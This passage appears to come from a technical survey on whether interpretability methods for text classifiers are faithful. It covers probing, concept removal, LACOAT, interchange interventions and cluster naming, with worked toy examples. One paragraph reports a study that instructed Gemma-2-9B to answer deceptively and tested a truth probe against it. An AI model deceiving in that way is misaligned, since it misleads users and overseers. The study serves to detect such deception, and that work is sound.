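| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
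| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but removing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about four for removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use that information. The result for grammatical roles is much weaker evidence because 738 of the 768 directions were removed, and BERT would hardly work after losing any 738 directions.

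Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a network may not need information that a probe can detect.

However, Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries only from the last hidden state before the output, and they suggest that BERT may have used it earlier. The boundaries also seemed to matter slightly when BERT had to predict masked words. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy on this task from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may well use this information only when the word is masked.

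### Mean projection and LEACE

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical roles and parts of speech with two more precise methods. Mean projection needs no trained probe. For each class, such as nouns, it averages the hidden states in that class, subtracts the average of all the others, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. Each method removed 41 directions for the 41 grammatical roles, whereas INLP removed 779.

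The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets. The original accuracy was again 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

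For two of the three properties, removing random directions damaged BERT more than removing the ones INLP targeted, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. The comparison is slightly biased against INLP, because its directions overlap and random ones hardly do. Removing 779 random directions should leave nothing of a hidden state with 768 numbers. Even without this bias, the comparison would not be useful at accuracies below 15%, because the model is too badly damaged.

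With mean projection and LEACE, removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the property lowered it by 4 to 29 points. Restoring the correct values raised accuracy to almost 97%, above the original level, probably because the extra labels and the retraining help on their own.

These results confirm that BERT uses all three properties, but they suggest that the first study greatly overstated how much. Removing fine parts of speech caused a loss of 82 points in 2020, compared with 29 using mean projection and 23 using LEACE. For grammatical roles, the loss was 87 points in 2020, compared with 15 using mean projection and 7 using LEACE. Most of the original damage must have come from other information that INLP removed along with the property. The exact sizes are uncertain because the two newer methods differ by a factor of two on grammatical roles and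 the published figures come from a single run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't obtain the data for phrase boundaries, but the finding that BERT doesn't need them is probably correct, because removing them did no damage even with INLP, the cruder method.

The averages also hide large differences between inputs. Removing coarse parts of speech by mean projection lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but had no effect on verbs. These figures are rough because each seems to come from only a few words.

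### When removing length also removes complaints

Even a precise method can make an unused property look important. The toy classifier has the hidden state (C, 10L) and multiplies length by zero. The average hidden state is (0.9, 10) for long reviews and (0.1, 0) for short ones, so mean projection for length removes the direction (0.8, 10). This changes a long review with a complaint from (1, 10) to about (0.20, −0.02), which raises its score from −2 to 0.4 and changes its label to "positive". The same happens to all 45 long complaints.

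In this example, LEACE also changes the labels of the 45 short reviews without a complaint. Both methods are working as intended. They remove whatever would help a linear probe predict a review's length, and knowing whether the review contains a complaint helps a lot.

Elazar and colleagues designed the control with correct values partly because they knew that removal could affect correlated properties. In the toy example, however, the control doesn't catch the mistake. Given the correct length, a retrained output layer can recover from the changed hidden state whether there was a complaint, and every label returns to what it was. The analyst would conclude that the labels had changed because length was removed.

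The problem disappears if the analyst uses 25 reviews from each of the four groups. Long and short reviews then include the same number of complaints, the direction to remove is (0, 10), and no labels change. The problem matters for cluster rules because analysts choose clusters for their correlation with the labels. Removing such a cluster may change many labels even if the classifier relies on something else.

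### Features that affect the probe but not the output

Two studies from 2026 compared what probes detect in language models with what affects the models' outputs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer by how closely each feature aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

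Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's own result much more than removing the shared ones did.

The researchers had selected the shared features partly for their effect on the answers, so it isn't surprising that these features affected the answers more. The gap was also much narrower when they ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe's own features changed 8.5%. That 8.5% is still far more than random features changed, so the probe had mostly found features with a weak effect rather than none.

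In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation for toxicity in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered that score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word always changed that word and hardly affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

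The model's task in this study was to continue a text. In one example, a report quotes an abusive message and then mentions the platform, and a likely next word is "removed". The model can predict that word without relying on the features the toxicity probe uses. If someone asked it whether the message was toxic, those features might well affect its answer.

### When either of two copies is enough

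Suppose a classifier stores the presence of a complaint in two places, A and B, and gives the label "negative" if A OR B is 1. For a review with a complaint, removal has these effects:

| Removed | A | B | A OR B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Negative |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Negative |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Negative |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |

When two components are redundant, an analyst who removes one at a time will conclude that the classifier uses neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because its usual experiments change one component and look for a change in the output. The problem is probably common, since *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in neural networks. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance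 after amnesic probing doesn't prove that the network ignores the removed information.

The solution is to remove components jointly. A component counts as used if removing it changes the label after some set of other components has already been removed. In the table, removing B leaves the label negative, and removing A as well makes it positive, so the classifier uses A. The comparison has to be with the network without B, because otherwise another component's effect could be attributed to an irrelevant one. In the toy classifier, removing complaint and length together changes labels, but so does removing complaint alone, so the joint removal does not show that the classifier uses length.

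As with deleted words, there are soon too many combinations to test every one. Mueller suggests removing the components found in one search and then searching again, or searching over sets of components from the start. In the A OR B example, only the search over sets would work, because removing either component alone doesn't change the output, so the first search would find nothing to remove.

Amnesic probing removes some duplicates. If A and B are part of the same hidden state and always equal, mean projection removes the direction (1, 1), which changes the values (1, 1) to (0, 0) and deletes both copies. But a copy in another token's hidden state would remain, and so might one in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the labels don't change, the analyst has shown only that the classifier can produce the same labels without the information removed from that hidden state.

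### Cluster paths

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) describe an input by the clusters it falls into at successive layers of a network. They developed the method for image classifiers, but it could in principle be applied to text. They run many images through a trained network, save the activity of several layers, and use k-means to sort each layer's activity into clusters. For a new image, they find the nearest cluster centre in each of these layers and list the cluster numbers in order. An image in cluster 2 of the first layer, cluster 5 of the second and cluster 1 of the third has the path 2 → 5 → 1.

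To measure faithfulness, they trained a random forest to predict the network's label from the path and calculated the forest's fidelity. The network sorts photographs of celebrities into five groups: four hair colours and "bald". They clustered three intermediate layers and the final layer.

| Clusters available to the forest | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
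| Intermediate layers only | 78% |
| Intermediate layers and 5 final clusters | 81% |
| 10 final clusters | 88% |
| 15 final clusters | about 90% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler present the last two figures as results for full paths, but the graph they cite shows only final-layer clusters. Based on the rise from 71% to 81%, they conclude that the intermediate layers provide a good deal of context about the model's decisions. They also say their method finds statistical correlations, not causes.

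The rise is weak evidence even for the more modest conclusion, because of what the final layer contains. It consists of five scores, one for each label, and the network picks the label with the highest. Once the scores are known, the earlier layers can't provide any further information about the label:

I(label; earlier layers | scores) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, where each step from hidden state to scores to answer can lose information but not add it. A forest given the exact scores could therefore match the network almost perfectly without using the intermediate layers.

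The forest reaches only 71% because five clusters are a crude summary of the scores. K-means groups images with similar scores, even when their highest scores are for different labels. An image that scores 2.1 for blond and 1.9 for brown will probably share a cluster with one that scores 1.9 for blond and 2.1 for brown, although their labels differ. The forest can't distinguish such images by their cluster, so anything that correlates with the label will improve its predictions.

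The toy reviews show how large this effect can be. If the classifier's scores all go into one final cluster, a forest can only guess and is right about 50% of the time. Adding the two length clusters as an intermediate layer raises this to 90%, although the classifier ignores length. With two final clusters, one for each score, the forest is right every time and length adds nothing. The classifier is the same throughout, so the 40-point gain shows that the forest lacked information, not that the classifier uses length.

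The published figures fit this account. The intermediate clusters alone match the network more often than the five final clusters do, even though the final scores fully determine the label. This is probably because three layers with five clusters each allow up to 125 combinations, which divide the images more finely than five clusters can. Kroeger and Bindschaedler note that the forest depends more on the intermediate layers when there are fewer final clusters. If the 88% and 90% figures come from the final layer alone, doubling its clusters helped more than adding all the intermediate ones.

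The network does use its intermediate layers, since all five scores depend on them, but we don't know whether the label depends on the differences that separate one cluster from another. Another experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggests that it often doesn't. When they shifted the photographs slightly and resized them, 22% of the cluster assignments changed but only 8% of the labels did. They see this as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable, but it could equally mean that many of the cluster boundaries make no difference to the label.

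A path also looks like a chain of causes, which can be misleading even if every link is real. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, cluster 2 could lead to cluster 5, and cluster 5 to the label "blond", even if the label would have been the same without cluster 2. Testing whether cluster 2 makes a difference requires changing the activity in the first layer and letting the network compute the rest.

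## Removing or exchanging a cluster inside the model

LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution) tests a cluster by changing a text classifier's hidden state without changing the text. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduced the method in 2024 and applied it to BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual version of RoBERTa) and Llama 2, all of which are now old models.

### How LACOAT removes a cluster

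LACOAT first runs the training texts through the classifier and saves the hidden states of the words. The clustering algorithm can't handle very large numbers of points, so LACOAT skips words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word. It also keeps the marker token of every text. For film reviews, it sorts these hidden states into 400 clusters.

Given a new text, LACOAT looks for the tokens with the most influence on the predicted label. It uses integrated gradients, a method that raises the input in 500 small steps from all zeros to its actual values and adds up how strongly the label's score responds to each token along the way. A logistic regression, which the researchers call the mapper, then assigns the hidden states of the influential tokens to clusters. (A language model also describes the clusters in words, but the descriptions play no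 part in the removal.)

To test whether the main cluster matters, the researchers average the hidden states in it and subtract this mean, μ, from the final representation of the text:

h′ = h − μ

The classifier then computes a label from h′. As a control, they subtract each of five random vectors of the same length as μ and average the results. The table gives the results for RoBERTa in percent. In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, using three labels instead of two.

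| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without cluster | Accuracy, random vector | Labels changed, cluster | Labels changed, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31 | 55.91 | 96.09 | 43.98 | 0.14 |
| Toxicity | 91.55 | 51.78 | 91.93 | 46.44 | 0.13 |
| Inference | 87.69 | 82.08 | 88.12 | 8.83 | 0.55 |

The researchers conclude that the clusters are crucial to the model's decisions. They suspect the effect on inference is smaller because the relevant information is spread over several clusters.

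The subtraction takes place in the last layer. For sentiment, the most influential token there is the marker token, as expected, because the output layer uses only that token. The removed cluster is therefore a group of similar reviews rather than similar words.

### What the subtraction takes away

Of the 400 sentiment clusters in RoBERTa's last layer, 254 draw more than 90% of their material from negative reviews, 126 draw more than 90% from positive reviews, and 20 are mixed. In over 99% of the training texts, the most influential token belongs to a cluster of the class that RoBERTa predicts. So when LACOAT subtracts a cluster from a review that RoBERTa classifies as positive, it nearly always subtracts the average of a positive cluster. The label may change because this removes what positive clusters have in common, and whatever distinguishes this cluster from the other 125 positive ones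 may be irrelevant.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the output layer computes the score w·h and gives the label "positive" if the score is above 0. Subtracting a vector v gives

w·(h − v) = w·h − w·v

so the score falls by w·v, whatever else v contains. Let w = (1, 0) and let the review have the hidden state h = (2, 1). One cluster of positive reviews praises the acting and has the mean (3, 0.5). Another praises the music and has the mean (3, −4).

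| Subtracted vector | New hidden state | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | Positive |
| Acting cluster, (3, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | Negative |
| Music cluster, (3, −4) | (−1, 5) | −1 | Negative |
| Only what the two have in common, (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 | Negative |
| Only what is special to the acting cluster, (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2 | Positive |

The two clusters have quite different means, but subtracting either has the same effect on the score. An analyst who tried only the acting cluster would conclude that the classifier had relied on praise for the acting. (RoBERTa classifiers usually have one more small layer between h and the scores, so the calculation is only approximate for them.)

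The random vectors do little to rule this out. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. The acting cluster's mean has a length of 3.04, and a random vector of that length would typically move the score by about 0.11, so the review would keep its label. Almost any vector that pointed in the direction of the class would have a larger effect than these random vectors, even one unrelated to the clusters.

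The number of changed labels is also suspicious. LACOAT subtracts the mean of the text's own cluster, so the sign of the new score depends on whether the text scored above or below that mean. In the example, the review scored 2 in a cluster with an average of 3, so it ended up below zero. A review with a score of 4 would have ended up at 1 and kept its label. Roughly half the texts in any cluster score below the average, so we should expect roughly half the labels to change, whatever the cluster is about. The results for sentiment (43.98%) and toxicity (46.44%) are close to that. But the same reasoning would predict far more than the 8.83% found for inference, so it can't fully explain the results.

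### Controls that could tell clusters apart

The experiment would be better if it also subtracted the mean of another cluster of the same class for comparison. If subtracting the music cluster's mean changes as many labels as subtracting the acting cluster's, the experiment shows only that the last layer represents the class, which we knew already.

LACOAT's mapper already provides a rough version of this control, because it often picks the wrong cluster. On hidden states held out from its training, it picked the right one 68.24% of the time in BERT's last layer and 70.83% in RoBERTa's, compared with about 100% in the first layer. The right cluster was among its top five predictions about 95% of the time, and the researchers think the last layer's clusters lie close together. An analyst could compare the texts where the mapper was right with those where it was wrong. If the labels changed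 equally often in both groups, it wouldn't matter much which cluster LACOAT removed.

Another control matches the two vectors by their effect on the class score. This can't reveal anything in the last layer of a linear two-label classifier, because two vectors that lower the score equally must produce the same label. In an earlier layer, which the rest of the network still has to process, the analyst could train a probe for the class, scale both vectors to shift the probe's score equally, and run the remaining layers. If the cluster's vector still changed more labels than the other vector, something other than the class direction would have to be responsible.

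Another advantage of earlier layers is that removing a cluster is less likely to remove the class, because more of the clusters are mixed. In RoBERTa, 354 of the 400 clusters are mixed in the sixth layer, but only 48 are in the ninth.

The analyst can also predict which labels should change. If the classifier uses complaints, removing the complaint cluster should change the labels of reviews that are negative because of a complaint, but not of those that also contain an insult. If the removal only shifts the class score, it should change the labels of the reviews closest to the borderline, whatever they are about. The published result for LACOAT is a total over texts with many different clusters removed, so it can't distinguish these two patterns.

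### Removal at an earlier layer

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) partly provide two of these controls in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. They train a network to reconstruct a higher layer's hidden states from a lower layer's, using 400 learned vectors. They assign each lower-layer hidden state to its nearest vector, so the vectors act much like cluster centres. For BERT and RoBERTa, the lower layer is the eighth.

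Garg and colleagues use projection, as in amnesic probing, to remove the most influential token's vector from the representation of the whole text. One control removes a random direction, and the other removes learned vectors used for other tokens. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a new probe they trained on the original representations.

| Model | Dataset | Original | Chosen vector removed | Other learned vector removed | Random direction removed |
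|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 87.77 | 5.94 | 61.97 | 81.90 |
| RoBERTa | Toxicity | 91.21 | 61.27 | 88.86 | 91.21 |
| RoBERTa | News topics | 72.75 | 9.92 | 28.63 | 68.75 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 82.48 | 53.11 | 77.64 | 82.37 |
| BERT | Toxicity | 89.95 | 73.72 | 86.06 | 89.95 |
| BERT | News topics | 74.58 | 64.92 | 73.65 | 74.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Film reviews | 87.27 | 61.13 | 70.59 | 87.51 |
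| Qwen2.5-3B | Toxicity | 83.12 | 58.09 | 65.22 | 83.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | News topics | 88.75 | 75.36 | 71.40 | 88.83 |

The other learned vectors did more damage than random directions in all nine rows, so random directions make the test too easy. The chosen vector still did more damage than the other learned vectors in eight of the nine rows, and Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is specific to the chosen vector.

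The control is too lenient to establish that, because it favors vectors far from the chosen one and doesn't match them by class. In the earlier example, projecting out the acting cluster's mean changes the score from 2 to −0.11, but projecting out the music cluster's mean changes it only to 1.76. The music mean points in a rather different direction from the review, so projection removes little of it. Yet both clusters are positive, and the output layer uses nothing that distinguishes them. Projecting out a distant control vector may therefore have little effect even when class is all that matters.

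The learned vectors also carry a good deal of class information. In one RoBERTa example, "entertainment" in a negative review maps to a vector with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews, while in a positive review it maps to a vector with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews.

The probe's 5.94% accuracy in the first row is another warning sign. Film reviews have two labels, so a probe with no information about the labels would be right about half the time. Reversing this probe's answers would make them right about 94% of the time, so the removal must have pushed most reviews across the probe's boundary instead of erasing their sentiment.

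Garg and colleagues also measure the effect of the removal with a probe, not with the classifier itself. They change the representation in the eighth layer but don't run BERT's or RoBERTa's remaining layers on it. The experiment therefore shows that the removal affects what a probe can extract, which may differ from what the model uses, as with the features for truth and toxicity in Gemma.

They also ran LACOAT's clustering through this procedure. For both BERT and RoBERTa, on all three datasets, removing a cluster's mean by projection lowered the probe's accuracy more than removing a random direction. With RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell to 62.71%, compared with 81.90% for a random direction. LACOAT's result therefore doesn't depend entirely on subtracting whole vectors in the last layer, but the question about class remains open.

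### Measuring the effect of an ablation

Many researchers call the directions or groups they remove "concepts", and they measure the effect of removal in different ways. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) compare five methods of finding concepts across seven classifiers and four datasets. Each method describes the hidden state as a combination of 20 concepts. They set one concept to zero, rebuild the hidden state and let the classifier's own remaining layers compute the label, which avoids the problem with the separate probe.

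The effect of removing or exchanging a cluster can be measured by the change in accuracy, the share of labels that change, and the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3, although the label stays the same.

Each measure can cover all texts or only those in which the concept is active. If a concept is active in 10 of 100 texts and removing it changes four labels, the rate is 4% over all texts and 40% over those 10. Both rates are useful for judging a cluster rule, because the first measures how much of the classifier's behaviour depends on the cluster and the second measures how much the cluster matters to the texts the rule covers.

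The table shows the second rate for three methods, in percent, averaged over the datasets. The researchers' own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that is trained to predict the model's labels.

| Method | BERT | GPT-J (6B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.04 | 8.97 | 16.03 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.86 | 12.03 | 17.56 |
| HI-Concept | 29.66 | 26.19 | 7.30 |

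HI-Concept ranks first on BERT and GPT-J but last on Llama. Le Bail and colleagues point out that its training already rewards something close to this measure. Its concepts do affect the classifier's labels, but a high rate of label changes isn't necessarily a sign of a good explanation, because the surest way to change labels is to remove the class direction itself, and a concept that merely restates the label explains nothing. HI-Concept's concepts were active in 39% to 62% of texts, depending on the model, while ClassifSAE's were active in 8% to 10%. The texts that activated a HI-Concept concept also had less in common. These results would make sense if some of HI-Concept's concepts were close to being labels.

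Ablation can still reveal differences between methods when their agreement with the labels is similar. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares four methods on a classifier of retinal photographs. All four had an accuracy of at least 0.99, but their scores for deleting concepts ranged from 0.455 to 0.954, where higher is better.

Some recent tools identify features without removing them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a program that sorts a classifier's internal features by how often they occur with a particular prediction or error. In a BERT model that classifies news articles, it found a feature that responds to sports statistics and nearly always accompanies the label "Sports". The program quickly finds candidates among 6,144 features, but its ranking is based on correlations, so someone still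 has to remove the feature and see how the predictions change. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does subtract concept vectors, to check the explanations that language models generate for their own labels.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested the quality of seven faithfulness measures. Some remove a concept from the hidden state by projection, and others move the hidden state very slightly towards the concept. The measures then record the change in the model's error, in all its output probabilities, or in the score of one output.

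Li and colleagues first checked whether each measure rated concepts consistently on different parts of the data. Six of the seven reached the usual standard of 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency. The exception combined small nudges with the change in the model's error. The average correlation between measures (Kendall's τ) was about 0.5, which means that two measures agreed on which of two concepts matters more about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

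The measures are thus fairly repeatable, but their results agree only moderately with one another. An analyst who reports only one should expect another to rank many concepts differently. Repeatability alone is also a weak reason to trust a measure, since LACOAT's comparison with random vectors would probably give much the same result every time. Li and colleagues studied small language models that predict the next word, so the exact figures may not hold for classifiers.

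### Exchanging values between texts

Removal has a basic drawback, which is that the network may never have encountered a hidden state with the cluster missing. Exchange tests avoid removing anything. They take a component's value from one text and put it into the network's computation on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention and the two texts the source and the base. The test has four steps:

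1. Run the network on the source and save the value of the component.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the component's value with the saved one.
3. Make the same exchange in the rule, and work out which label it now predicts.
4. Compare this prediction with the network's new label.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, calls the rule's prediction the counterfactual label. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges in which the network outputs that label. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats it as a graded measure of how well the rule describes the network. If the rule's prediction matches the network's output in every exchange, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

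This requirement is much stricter than fidelity. The toy classifier stores each review as (C, 10L) but ignores length, yet the rule "long means negative" has a fidelity of 90%. Suppose the base is a short review without a complaint and the source is a long review with one. If we exchange only the number for length, the rule predicts "negative", but the network computes 1 − 3·0 = 1 and still outputs "positive", so the rule fails. If we exchange only the number for complaint, the rule "complaint means negative" correctly predicts that the output changes to "negative".

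The table shows what happens if every review serves as the base for every source. The last column counts only the pairs for which the rule predicts that the base's label will change.

| Exchanged part | Rule | All pairs | Pairs where the rule expects a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number for complaint | Complaint means negative | 100% | 100% |
| Number for length | Long means negative | 50% | 10% |
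| Whole hidden state | Long means negative | 90% | 90% |
| Direction between the average short and average long review | Long means negative | 95% | 100% |

The second row shows why the last column is useful. When base and source have the same length, the exchange does nothing and the rule is still right 90% of the time. These easy cases raise the average to 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which ran exchange tests on BERT for a language inference task, therefore calculated its success rates only from exchanges with a change in the output label. It tested 14 intermediate steps of a hypothetical reasoning process, such as working out the negation or the verb phrase, at various token positions in 11 of BERT's layers. With so many places to try, some successes could be luck, so it is safer to choose the place on one set of texts and measure its success rate on another.

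The exchange in the third row replaces too much. The network's output depends only on its last hidden state, so replacing that entire state always produces the source's label. The result is just the rule's fidelity.

The fourth row is more worrying for cluster rules. An analyst who doesn't know which number stores length might use the direction from the average short review to the average long one, (0.8, 10). As with mean projection, this direction also carries information about complaints. With the same base and source as before, the base changes from (0, 0) to about (0.80, 10.02), and its score falls from 1 to −1.4. The false rule passes every test in which it predicts a change. It correctly fails when there are equal numbers of all four kinds of review.

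A cluster is a region of hidden states, so the analyst has to choose which part of a state to exchange, and the direction between cluster averages is a natural choice. In a real network, an analyst cannot balance the texts for every correlated feature, but can balance them for the obvious ones. Exchanging a chosen part can also give direct evidence that the output layer does not use the difference between two clusters. For example, the acting and music clusters differ only in their second number, and exchanging this number between two reviews never changes the score.

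More elaborate methods translate the hidden state into new coordinates, exchange values there and translate the result back. They can find information that is spread over many neurons, but they also let the analyst choose the coordinates. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) warns that a success means less if the analyst has a very flexible way of matching the rule to the network. It also criticises interchange accuracy for checking only the final output. A rule with several steps could produce the right labels after every exchange even if its intermediate steps were wrong.

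Exchange tests can also be part of training. *CAuSE* (2025) explains classifiers that combine several types of input, such as text and images. It trains its explanations to respond to exchanges as the classifier does. This seems a better training target than agreement on ordinary inputs. But as with HI-Concept, a good score on the training target is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a good score on a test the method wasn't trained to pass.

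Few rules will pass an exchange test for every pair of texts, and a single average doesn't show where they fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a way to locate these failures. In one experiment, it exchanged hidden states between pairs of prompts, drawn from 512 that a language model had answered correctly, and recorded which results the proposed explanation predicted. It then used this network of pairs to separate the inputs that the explanation covers well from those it doesn't. For a cluster rule, this method could show that "complaint means negative" describes how the classifier handles short reviews of shoes but not long reviews of software.

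## Whether a cluster's name describes it correctly

Removal and exchange tests change numbers inside the network, so their results don't depend on what the analyst calls a cluster, but a reader of the rule sees only the name. Suppose a classifier uses a cluster of complaints, which the analyst has named "refund requests" because the first few examples mentioned refunds. A shop that reads "refund requests mean negative" might overhaul its refund policy while the classifier continues to respond to complaints about rude staff.

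Fidelity won't reveal a wrong name either, because the software that applies the rule assigns texts to clusters without using their names. Gao and colleagues tried one set of variables with names such as "erci" and "pekt", and its rules matched the classifiers slightly more often than the rules with readable names did.

### Keywords for neurons

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) build rules from single neurons and then look for words to describe them. For each neuron and each label, they search for the threshold t with the highest purity:

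purity(t) = share of the label's texts with a value of at least t + share of all other texts with a value below t

Purity is about 1 for a useless neuron and 2 for one that separates the label perfectly. Each of the 15 best neurons for a label provides a predicate, a condition that holds when the neuron reaches its threshold. Each text with that label switches on some of these neurons, and every distinct pattern of activation becomes a candidate rule. A decision tree then condenses the candidates into shorter rules.

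Readers can't interpret a rule such as "neurons 298 and 242 are on, so the label is sadness". Geng and colleagues therefore mask one word of a text at a time and run the network again. If masking a word switches off a predicate, they record the word as one of that predicate's keywords, along with the word's rough position, such as "near the end" or "after the subject".

The experiment used DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules built from the first layer gave the right label for 38.92% of test tweets. Rules built from the sixth layer reached 80.58%, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%.

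Equal accuracy doesn't show that the rules and the model agree on individual tweets. Each is wrong on about 19.4% of the tweets, so they could agree on anywhere from 61% of them, if their errors never overlap, to nearly all of them, if they make the same mistakes. Geng and colleagues report a fidelity of 90% to 93% for small networks on four datasets without text, but they don't report fidelity for DistilBERT.

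The 80.58% is also the accuracy of rules that use neurons, whereas a reader sees keywords. To test the keywords for sadness, Geng and colleagues compared them with EmoLex, a dictionary of emotion words that labels a tweet as sad if it contains any word on its sadness list. The keywords had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex. EmoLex's top words for sadness include "terrorism" and "offended", while the keywords include "mourn" and "nightmare".

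EmoLex is an easy baseline to beat because it wasn't compiled for these tweets. A list of the words most typical of sad tweets, chosen without looking at the network, would have been a better comparison. Also, the F1 score measures how well the keywords find sad tweets, not how well they describe the predicates. The score of 0.499 is low, which means that either many sad tweets contain none of the keywords or many other tweets contain them.

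Some keywords rest on very little evidence. One neuron in the fifth layer has a purity of 1.77 for joy, so it must be on for at least 77% of the joyful tweets. Its only listed keyword is "heyday", because masking that word switched the neuron off once. Most keywords for the top neurons in the last two layers rest on one to three such cases. These neurons may respond to several words at once, in which case masking a single word would rarely switch them off. The method works better when one word dominates. For example, masking "sad" switched off one of the sadness neurons in the sixth layer in 25 of 31 cases.

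### Names that rarely appear in the text

*J-Miner* names each scorecard variable after the word that the Jacobian lens reads from the hidden states. Gao and colleagues checked how often that word also occurs in the text, then refitted the scorecards twice, once without these literal matches and once with only them. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Activations with the word in the text | Fidelity, all activations | Fidelity, without literal matches | Fidelity, literal matches only |
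|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 5.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 76.7 |
| Tweet sentiment | 4.1 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| Formality | 27.0 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 83.5 |
| Film reviews | 6.6 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 65.7 |
| Toxicity | 1.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 45.8 |
| Sarcasm | 13.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
| Mean | 9.8 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 63.3 |

Even the average of 9.8% is generous, because it would count "bad" inside "badge" as a literal match. Removing the literal matches hardly changes the fidelity. Keeping only those matches lowers it to 63.3%, and on toxicity the scorecard then does worse than always predicting the more common label.

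A reader who takes *hate* to mean "the comment contains the word 'hate'" will nearly always be wrong about why the variable is active. In the logical rules, "not *bad*" is just as easy to misread. It means that the lens didn't read out "bad" at any position, not that the text calls something "not bad". Gao and colleagues write that the names identify readouts and don't carry the words' ordinary meanings.

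All 96 variables across the six tasks were associated with the same label on new texts as on the texts used to choose them, so a reader who knows that *amazing* goes with positive tweets can expect that tendency to hold for new tweets. But a reader can't tell from the name which texts will activate the variable. In the tweet about *Twilight*, *amazing* was active at "soooo", so it may respond to emphasis as well as praise. "Dark" and "shameless" activated *hate*, so "hostility" might be a good name for it. The low share of literal matches rules out only a literal reading of the names, and a looser one could still be right.

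### Descriptions written by a language model

LACOAT, the method from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, names its clusters with whole sentences. For a film review classifier, it prompts ChatGPT with the review being explained and sentences from the cluster, requesting the most prominent relation between them.

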